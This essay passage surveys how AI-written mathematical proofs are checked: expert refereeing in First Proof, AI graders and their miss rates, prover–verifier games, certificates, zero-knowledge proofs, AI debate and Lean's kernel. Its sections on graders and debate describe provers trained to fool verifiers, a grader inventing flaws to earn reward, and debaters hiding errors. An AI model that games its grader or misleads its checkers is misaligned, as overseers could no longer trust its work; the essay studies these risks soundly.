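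In 2025 Mochizuki supported translating the theory into Lean to settle the question regardless of anyone's standing. A Lean proof of Corollary 3.12 would decide the matter in his favour if the formal statement was the right one. A failed attempt would decide much less, since supporters could blame the translation. Formalising the definitions alone might help, because both sides would have to specify exactly when two copies of an object count as the same, which is where they disagree.

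### Human judges and AI proofs

Early prose proofs by AI systems were so poor that judging them was easy. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for complete proofs. Human judges experienced in such contests gave the best model tested that spring about a quarter of the marks, and most of the others less than 5%. Two models that graded the same answers gave marks up to 20 times too high. A year later, GPT-5.4 came close to full marks.

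*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to research mathematics. In February 2026 it posed ten questions that had come up in the organizers' own work. They had already proved the answers, each in about five pages, but had not published them. Anyone could try the questions for about a week. There was no formal grading scheme, so the results depended on who was judging. When the organizers tested two public models, the best answers were essentially right on two of the ten questions. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five of an internal model's ten attempts were probably correct. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) counted six correct answers for Google's system by majority vote of the experts consulted, who were split on one of the six. Together, the answers counted by the two companies cover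 eight of the ten questions.

The lists also differ in how much a reader can rely on an answer. OpenAI published an attempt at every question. *RMA* (2026) notes that Aletheia has no released answer for four of them, and most experts accepted the six answers it did give. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second question was likely to be right, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis.

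That commentary describes how hard some of the errors were to find, even for the person who had set the question. Abouzaid's question was about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. He could tell in advance that the best AI answers must have a gap, because they adjusted the surface near each corner and each edge without discussing whether the adjustments were compatible. Finding the false step in one of them still took a careful reading. The step assumed that the neighbourhoods of the corners and edges need not overlap. A referee who had not already solved the problem might have missed it.

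The second round, in June, resembled journal refereeing more closely. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves and gave the 39 anonymous answers to 30 specialists, so that two or three specialists refereed each answer. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that another specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an academic system that calls several commercial models, reports passes on six.

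The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Checking a paper by sampling is therefore less reliable than it is with a human author, whose careful work on the easy lemmas is some evidence of careful work elsewhere. One answer to a probability problem relied on a lemma attributed to earlier papers. The lemma did not seem to be in those papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it.

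In First Proof's third round, in October, wrong answers lost points, so a system did better to submit nothing than to guess. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. A system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) provided for separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a correct proof could still do badly. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative marks for exposition.

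These are probably the most careful judgements of AI-written research proofs so far. In June, 30 specialists met for two days to referee 39 answers of at most 12 pages each, which took about a day and a half of expert time per answer. At that rate, the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 days of expert time, even if none were longer than 12 pages.

### AI graders

AI systems could save that time by doing the grading, but some AI grading does not involve reading the proof. *Continual Graph Memory* tested another system on the October problems and had a language model compare that system's results with the published answers. The paper notes that this comparison is not a review of the proofs.

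Grading a proof is a different skill from writing one, so *QEDBENCH* measures the two separately. Barkallah and colleagues cite the example of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was right only half the time when it graded proofs from the same kind of contest.

The simplest way to grade a proof with AI is to give a model the whole proof and ask it to list the errors. Barkallah and colleagues compared this with a method they call pseudo-formalization. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of small blocks, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The same model then checks each block separately, taking the results of earlier blocks as given, and a final step determines which complaints are serious. In one competition proof, an early block showed that a set cannot contain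 both a number d and its negative −d. A later block treated this as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. That does not follow, since the set might contain 1 and −2. This kind of error is easier to spot when the two claims are side by side in a short block than when they are many pages apart.

The researchers tried both methods on three collections of proofs with known errors:

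| Proofs | Grader | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% with either method |
| 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had corrected | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | Roughly 60%, more with blocks |
| 16 First Proof answers with 24 errors that referees had found | GPT-5.5, one run | 54% for the whole proof, 66% with blocks |

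These numbers measure the share of errors a grader finds, which is different from its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs it passes. A proof with three errors fails as soon as the grader catches one. But if a proof has a single fatal error, a grader that finds 54% of errors will miss it nearly half the time. The graders also raised false alarms. About a quarter of their complaints about the First Proof answers matched nothing the referees had found. The last collection has only 16 proofs, three of them correct, so its percentages are rough.

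A grader can also correctly reject a proof but misidentify the error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) discusses an invalid answer from Aletheia to one of the February questions. The real error concerns multiplicity and is hard to spot. An unguided AI checker is likely to object instead to a harmless assumption that specialists accept by convention in this setting. The rejection would be correct, but fixing the supposed flaw would leave the proof broken. The test sets in *FaithSieve* (2026) guard against this by requiring graders to identify the first wrong step, which experts had already marked, in each of 550 proofs.

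Another approach is to translate the prose into Lean and have Lean's kernel check the proof. Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, had one small model write a solution as a chain of lemmas, a second translate each lemma, and a third prove the translations. They found almost no false acceptances, but their method could not handle geometry or most higher mathematics, and it rejected correct solutions that were not in the required form. However, when a problem was very easy, such as finding the greatest common divisor of three numbers, Lean could sometimes prove the theorem even though the solution was badly structured. The check then established that the theorem was true, but not that the prose proof was correct. A stronger AI prover can do this with harder theorems, so a successful translation is better evidence for a result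 than for the original argument.

### What happens when a prover learns from its grader?

The proofs discussed so far did not depend on the grader, but they do when a system writes many attempts and keeps the ones that pass. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs, and a problem is too hard for the system, so all its attempts are wrong. If it makes 100 attempts with unrelated mistakes, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so anyone who sees only an attempt that passed learns almost nothing from the fact that it did.

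Training makes this worse because it rewards the system for whatever the grader accepts, so the system learns which mistakes the grader overlooks. Barkallah and colleagues describe a related failure, which other researchers call a "cognitive well", in which a grader keeps missing the same basic mistake across a whole family of attempts. The remedy was to extract the doubtful lemmas from the proof and check them in a fresh conversation. A human expert working with the system is harder to fool in this way. When Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT in 2025 to work on a 42-year-old optimization problem, ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts that Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back, and eventually had a proof.

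Prover–verifier games use the contest between prover and grader to train both. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in 2024, using school-level word problems with known answers. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a much larger model, the prover, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round they trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, so it gradually learned to recognize the tricks.

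Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier to follow. Human readers with little time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, but they judged the sneaky ones less accurately. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people made more mistakes when they checked its work. The researchers called the helpful prover's lower accuracy a legibility tax.

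The 2024 experiment needed problems with known answers, because the rewards depended on whether a solution was right. Nobody can supply that label for an open problem. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, trained a prover on the scores of an AI grader that read whole proofs. Its developers found that the grader could earn good marks by inventing flaws in bad proofs, so they added a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed. As the prover improved, they also used more computing power to grade its hardest proofs, and retrained the grader on the results. The prover reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems, which shows that the method can produce good proofs. But olympiad proofs are short, and human markers can catch a grader's mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write in blocks from the start, which would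 set a definite standard of legibility, but they have not yet tried it.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

Suppose two readers each miss 40% of errors. Together they miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they both miss the same errors. In that case, the second reader makes people more confident in the proof without catching any more errors.

Repeated runs of one AI model tend to miss the same errors, at least on hard material. The plain grader found 54% of the errors in the First Proof answers in a single run, and extra runs found hardly anything new. If the runs had been independent, four of them would have caught about 96%. Extra runs raised the share found by checking in blocks only from 66% to 71%. Ten favourable reports from one model should therefore count for little more than one.

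Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than one would hope, because they learn from much the same web. GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting the false step in the invalid Aletheia proof because counterexamples were hard to find on the web and the model did not already know any. Other models may well have trouble with the same step.

People share blind spots too. The twelve referees of the Kepler proof worked through it in a common seminar and all stopped at the same obstacle, so their 99% certainty was closer to one very thorough opinion than to twelve independent ones. Many mathematicians who doubt Mochizuki's proof have not worked through the papers and rely on Scholze and Stix, so they would be mistaken if those two were. Supporters who learned the theory from Mochizuki or his close colleagues have the same problem. First Proof took some precautions against this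 in June. Its referees did not know which system had written an answer, could ask each other only for clarification of the mathematics, and were told to make up their own minds.

Agreement between readers is more convincing when they have checked the proof in different ways. One might follow the argument line by line while another tests a key lemma on numerical examples, or tries to prove it without looking at the author's proof. Simpson never found the faulty step in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper, but his counterexample did not rely on their reasoning, so it could not repeat their mistake.

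## Which results can be checked quickly, without an explanation or the full proof?

When a result comes with a certificate, readers can check it themselves without trusting the author or waiting for a referee. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. More than two centuries later, Édouard Lucas devised a test that can show a number is composite, meaning not prime, without finding any of its factors. He announced that his calculations indicated 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite. A reader who doubted this could only redo the calculations. Lucas was right about 2⁶⁷ − 1 but wrong about 2⁸⁹ − 1, which is prime.

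The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, gave the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the factors was laborious. Cole first searched the whole numbers up to sixteen million for a factor, without success. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and found a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783. According to a famous story, Cole presented the result by silently multiplying the factors on a blackboard, and later said that the work had taken "three years of Sundays". Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, points out that both details come from Eric Temple Bell, a writer historians tend to distrust. Checking the multiplication takes a few minutes with a pencil, and it works whether or not the factors are prime.

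### The Jacobian counterexample

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a certificate too. Alpöge posted it on the evening of 19 July 2026, US time. The post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, thanked the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem and Claude Fable 5 for working during the World Cup final. The formula sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point with these coordinates:

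- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to confirm that the rule sends different points to the same place and that its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The new coordinates are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

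The determinant is calculated from a table of nine partial derivatives, each giving the rate at which one new coordinate changes when x, y or z changes and the other two stay fixed. At the point (0, 0, 0) the rows of the table are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. To show that it is −2 at every point, one has to expand it with x, y and z left as letters. Tao noted that the result could have terms of degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one. All of them have to be zero, and they are, which Tao said looks like "a massive miracle". An algebra program can confirm this almost at once.

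Other people confirmed the result within hours. A little over two hours after the announcement, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan (2026) posted the formula and the three points on another network and wrote that the example was easy to check, so it was undoubtedly correct. By early afternoon in London, the mathematician John Baez (2026) had written that "a bunch of us" had checked it. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said that somebody had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up that morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) then verified it independently in Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also covered every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the rule leaves unchanged.

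Understanding the formula took longer than checking it. Mathew told Roytburg that people could see it was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. So three different inputs give the same output. If the cubic changes slightly, one can still tell which factor was which, so different inputs that are close together never give the same output, which corresponds to a determinant that is never zero. Tao showed by calculation that the inputs, suitably restricted, form a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, but he did not have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. In September, van den Essen (2026) worked out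 in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* how a person could have found such an example with elementary mathematics. He had studied the conjecture since 1985, and it was not clear to him how the AI-assisted search had found the formula.

### "There exists" and "for all"

Cole and Alpöge each claimed that something exists, and each could prove it by giving an example. Most theorems are about all cases, so one example cannot prove them.

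Suppose someone claims that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but as Quanta Magazine (2024) points out, a checker who receives one only has to look at every border. The opposite claim, that no such colouring exists, is about every possible colouring, and a map with 50 regions has 3⁵⁰ of them, about 7 × 10²³.

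NP, the class in the P versus NP question, consists of the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate. "Short" means the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Whether a map has a three-colouring is one such question. Most computer scientists believe that some maps without a three-colouring have no short certificate showing this, though nobody has proved it.

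One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture about all cases, so once somebody has found one, the conjecture is often much easier to refute than it would be to prove. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, so checking a finite number of them can't prove it. But a single nontrivial zero with a different real part would refute it, and anyone told the location of that zero could confirm it by numerical calculation.

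Some "for all" claims do have short certificates, because mathematicians have found a theorem that turns them into existence claims. For example, 23 is prime because no whole number from 2 to 22 divides it. Henry Pocklington showed in 1914 that two suitable numbers, such as 2 and 11, are enough to prove this. The number 11 is prime, divides 22 and is larger than √23 − 1. Dividing 2²² by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, and 2² − 1 = 3 has no common factor greater than 1 with 23. These facts guarantee that 23 is prime. For a number with hundreds of digits, the same method can replace a search through more possible factors than any computer could try.

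Conversely, an existence claim may be hard to check even when the object is available. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written argument for a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a formal proof, as he recounts in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Four hours later the colleague had a proof in 1,076 lines of Lean, written by Claude Fable. Buzzard confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement was right and that Lean accepted the proof. The formal proof of an AI-found counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős took 1.2 million lines. That conjecture is about how fast a count can grow as a set of points gets larger, so no single set of points could refute it.

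### Certificates for exhaustive searches

If a "for all" claim covers only finitely many cases, a complete record of the search can serve as a certificate, but the record may be enormous. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham asked whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

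The certificate for 7,824 is just a list of colours. For 7,825, the researchers had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. Their program ruled out huge groups of colourings at once. It ran for about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of nearly 200 terabytes.

Roughly speaking, each line of the proof is a condition that a suitable colouring would have to meet, and it follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. For example, if every suitable colouring makes 5 or 12 red, and also makes 5 red or 12 blue, then every suitable colouring makes 5 red. The last line is a contradiction, so no suitable colouring exists. A separate and much simpler program checked the lines, so nobody has to trust the complicated program that did the search. The researchers also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can rebuild the whole proof.

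Any formal proof can be seen as a certificate in this sense, because it confirms that the statement has a proof. But a proof assistant normally has to go through all of it. A checker who accepts a tiny chance of error can avoid going through the whole proof.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently proposed a similar one.

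Suppose the prover claims that two networks have different shapes, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. This is a "for all" claim, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. The verifier can instead test the prover by secretly picking one of the networks at random, scrambling its labels, and asking which network it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the shapes differ. If they are the same, the scrambled network could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

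More powerful protocols rely on a fact about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable have the same value at no more than d points, so their values will probably differ at a randomly chosen point. A similar rule holds for several variables. Someone without an algebra program could use this rule to check Alpöge's map by choosing x, y and z at random from a million values each and calculating the determinant at that point. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 there would be at most 18 in a million.

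In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this fact in a protocol called sumcheck. The prover claims to know what a polynomial adds up to when each variable takes the values 0 and 1 in every combination. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for the verifier to add up. A small example is

g(x, y, z) = x²y + yz + 2xz,

where the prover claims that the eight values add up to 8. Both sides keep only remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

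1. The prover adds up g over y and z, leaving x as a letter, and sends 2x² + 4x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 7 = 8, as claimed. The verifier then picks a random value, say x = 5, where the polynomial equals 71.
2. The prover now has to justify 71. With x = 5, adding up g over z gives 51y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 61 = 71 and picks y = 3, which gives 163, or 62 after division by 101.
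3. With x = 5 and y = 3, the prover sends 13z + 75. The verifier checks that 75 + 88 = 163, which again leaves 62, and picks z = 8, which gives 179, or 78.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 3, 8) directly. It is 75 + 24 + 80 = 179, which also leaves 78, so the verifier accepts.

The verifier calculated g once instead of eight times. With 100 variables, it would still need only one value of g, after 100 short rounds.

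Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 9. The true polynomial in step 1 would fail the check, so the prover would have to send a false one, perhaps 2x² + 5x + 1. At x = 5 this gives 76 instead of 71, so the prover then has to justify another false value. This repeats each round until the verifier calculates g and finds that it does not match, unless a random choice is a value where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. That can happen for at most 2 of the 101 values in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, so the total chance of accepting a false sum is at most 4/101, or about 4%. For n variables, each with degree at most d, and a prime p, the bound is nd/p. Using the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101 would bring the bound for this example below 1 in 10¹⁷.

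Sumcheck applies to logic because logical conditions can be written as polynomials, with 1 for true, 0 for false, multiplication for "and", and 1 − x for "not x". The polynomial equals 1 for every solution and 0 for everything else, so its sum is the number of solutions. Proving that the sum is 0 therefore proves that there are no solutions. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time.

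The weakness of these protocols is how much the prover must compute. For the Pythagorean triples problem, the straightforward prover would have to add up 2⁷⁸²⁵ values, while the 200-terabyte proof took two days to produce. Practical systems therefore apply the protocols to a computation the prover has already finished, such as checking a formal proof.

### Reading a proof in a few random places

Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues proved the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem in 1992. It is about proofs that somebody has written out in full, and it implies that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof of the claimed length, the checker rejects any text it is given with a probability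 of at least one half. Repeating the check 20 times with fresh random choices reduces the chance of a wrong acceptance to less than one in a million.

Spot checks work badly on ordinary proofs. If one line out of 17 million is wrong, someone who reads 20 random lines has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of finding it. The PCP theorem's method of rewriting proofs uses polynomials to spread any mistake across the whole text, much as a false polynomial in sumcheck differs from the true one almost everywhere.

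Early versions of the rewriting made proofs impractically long. Later versions lengthen them far less, but somebody still has to supply a complete formal proof, and a computer has to process all of it. The prover must also be prevented from changing the text after learning which places the checker will read. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to do this by having the prover first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. A fingerprint can also replace the checker's random choices, which turns the exchange into a single file.

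SNARKs developed from these ideas. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes them as proof systems that convince a verifier that a computer performed a calculation correctly, without the verifier having to repeat it. The guarantee usually depends on cryptographic assumptions, so a prover with enough computing power could forge a proof.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser and Micali developed the idea with Rackoff after wondering how to prevent cheating in online poker, where each player has to prove that their hand is random without showing the cards.

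A prover can convince a verifier that a map has a three-colouring without revealing it. Before each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random, for instance by swapping red and blue throughout the map, and puts each region's colour in a sealed envelope. The verifier picks one border and opens the envelopes on either side. If the map has no valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides, or an envelope must contain something other than one of the three colours. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier therefore has at least a 1% chance of catching a false claim in each round, and the prover's chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. If the prover is honest, the verifier sees only two different colours, chosen at random by the shuffle, in each round.

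Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues note in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* that zero-knowledge protocols exist for every problem in NP, and they extend practical methods to proofs that a set of logical conditions has no solution. Deciding whether a formal statement has a proof of at most a given length is in NP, because such a proof can be checked quickly. A mathematician could therefore convince others that a theorem has a proof without revealing the proof.

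Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford built a system called zkPi that does this for Lean. In 2024 they reported that its proofs were short and that it could handle about 58% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14% of those in Mathlib, within four and a half minutes each. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, one purpose of zkPi is to protect sensitive information in Lean proofs about the properties of computer systems.

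zkPi supports only part of Lean's logic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran an existing checker for the full language inside software that can certify each step of a program. They measured the cost for the theorem that n + m = m + n:

| Method | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean proof | Not measured | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
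| Certificate that may reveal the proof | 2 minutes | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| Zero-knowledge certificate | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

For such a small theorem, checking the zero-knowledge certificate takes about 100 times as long as checking the proof itself. The certificate was about the same size for all three theorems tested, so for a very long proof it could save the reader a lot of work. However, the prover would need even more computation than it does now, which is already a lot. Even without secrecy, producing the certificate took about 46,000 times as long as an ordinary check of the proof. A second system by Wang and colleagues, which used a simplified logic, could not certify that √2 is irrational because the computation was too large.

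Zero-knowledge proofs are already used outside mathematics. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) lists uses in cryptocurrencies, voting systems, image authentication and proving that a piece of software has a vulnerability. According to Wang and colleagues, Google also used one to support its claim when it announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much internet traffic. The proof was meant to let outsiders verify the claim without giving attackers the method.

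The security company Trail of Bits then found bugs in the code that Google had used to show that the algorithm was correct. It exploited them to produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that it knew an even more efficient algorithm, which it did not have. The cryptography worked as intended, but it certified only that Google's program had accepted some hidden input. With an ordinary proof, a suspicious reader could have looked at the input and seen the trick. One remedy is to prove the software correct, and *ArkLib* describes a growing Lean library of such proofs for sumcheck and other protocols.

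### What the prover has to have already

When OpenAI announced on 21 September that it had resolved more than 100 open problems, it wanted people to believe it had proofs that it was not yet ready to show. Zero-knowledge proofs could have supported that claim without revealing the proofs themselves. To produce them, OpenAI would have needed a complete formal proof for each problem, and it would have had to publish a formal statement of each theorem. Those statements would have told competitors which problems were within reach and whether each conjecture was true or false.

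These protocols do not work on a prose proof, because they cannot check whether a phrase like "by standard arguments" stands for a real argument. A company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a prose proof and later show that it had the text on that date. This might settle a dispute over who was first, but it would not show whether the proof is correct.

For the same reason, none of these methods can check a bare assertion. Sumcheck needs a prover who can answer the verifier's questions, and the PCP theorem needs a proof to rewrite. If a laboratory announces only that its model has settled a conjecture, outsiders have no answers or proof to check.

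### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 to extend the idea to claims that nobody has formalized. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than either. Suppose one system defends a proof with a million steps. Its opponent points to the half that contains a mistake, then to the quarter that contains it, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the judge has to examine only one step. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited computing power could settle the same very large class of problems that Shamir's interactive proofs cover.

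Real debaters do not argue perfectly, and human judges can be swayed by a persuasive but wrong argument. Still, in an encouraging 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI systems debated questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The debaters could support their answers with verified quotations from the story, but there would be no such quotations in a debate about a new proof.

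Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more serious difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible pieces that no one, including the honest opponent, can tell which piece is wrong. Mathematicians have faced the same problem when no one was being dishonest. In a debate over Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, Simpson would have had a counterexample but no faulty step to show the judge.

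## How does a proof assistant check a proof that nobody has read?

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so it can reject a wrong proof even if nobody knows where the mistake is. In a debate, somebody has to find the faulty step, because the judge examines only one. Lean checks each step by type-checking, which programmers have used for decades to catch errors in their code.

### Statements as types

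Programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text. If a function needs a whole number and a programmer gives it text instead, a type-checker rejects the program before it runs. In Lean, 3 has the type `Nat`, the type of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type whose objects are the proofs of that statement. The type 2 = 2 has an object because everything equals itself, while the type 2 = 3 has none. Proving a theorem means building an object of the right type, and Lean checks the proof by confirming that the object has that type. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence, and The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes it as the idea underlying proof assistants.

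A proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. A proof that n + 0 = n for every whole number n is also a function, which returns a proof that 5 + 0 = 5 when given 5 and a proof that 6 + 0 = 6 when given 6. The type of the result depends on the input, which is why logicians call Lean's logic a dependent type theory.

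### One theorem from start to finish

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a very small theorem as an example: if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. A user or an AI system might write:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The first tactic assumes p ∧ q and names its proof h. The next one splits the goal, q ∧ p, into the goals q and p. The last two prove q with the right half of h and p with the left half.

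The elaborator, a large part of Lean, runs these tactics and fills in whatever the user left out. Its output is a proof term, the object that is supposed to have the theorem as its type:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The kernel receives this term and the statement, and never sees the tactics. It works out the type of the term from the inside:

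1. By assumption, h has the type p ∧ q.
2. `And.right` turns an object of type p ∧ q into one of type q, and `And.left` turns it into one of type p.
3. `And.intro q p` needs a proof of q followed by a proof of p. It gets them in that order, so the result has the type q ∧ p.
4. The whole term is therefore a function from p ∧ q to q ∧ p. That is the statement of the theorem, so the kernel accepts it.

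If someone swapped the two halves, `And.intro q p` would get a proof of p where it needs a proof of q, and the kernel would reject the term.

Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate. The usual proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is an object called `rfl`, which proves only statements of the form a = a. The kernel accepts it after calculating that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. Checking whether two different-looking expressions are the same is one of the most complicated things the kernel does.

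Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it by name, and the kernel checks only that the theorem's statement fits where it is used. Mathlib had about 283,000 theorems available in 2026, according to the university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. Checking a proof with millions of lines consists of a very large number of small checks like those for `and_swap`, so no person or program has to take in the whole argument at once.

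### Why nobody has to trust the search

A user could replace all four tactics in `and_swap` with `grind`, which tells Lean to search for a proof. More often, the user supplies an idea and leaves the routine work to a tactic. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, gives a four-line proof that the square of an odd number is odd. If the number is 2k + 1, the user only has to tell Lean that its square is one more than twice 2k² + 2k, and a tactic does the algebra. Lean returns an error message if someone tries to prove that 3 is odd by claiming that it equals 2 × 2 + 1.

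The kernel can check a proof term without any information about how it was found. The elaborator and the tactics contain tens of thousands of lines of code, but the *Lecture 4* notes point out that bugs in them cannot make a false theorem pass, as long as the kernel checks the term they produce. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a Spanish introduction to Lean, compares the kernel to an auditor, who can see whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

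This makes Lean well suited to AI systems, which may produce thousands of wrong proofs before a right one. With that many attempts, a wrong prose proof will probably get past an AI grader, but a sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs. If the kernel has a soundness bug, though, more attempts mean more chances to hit it. Although both are programs, there is little reason to expect Lean's checker and an AI model to make the same mistakes. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the model is statistical, while the checker applies fixed rules literally.

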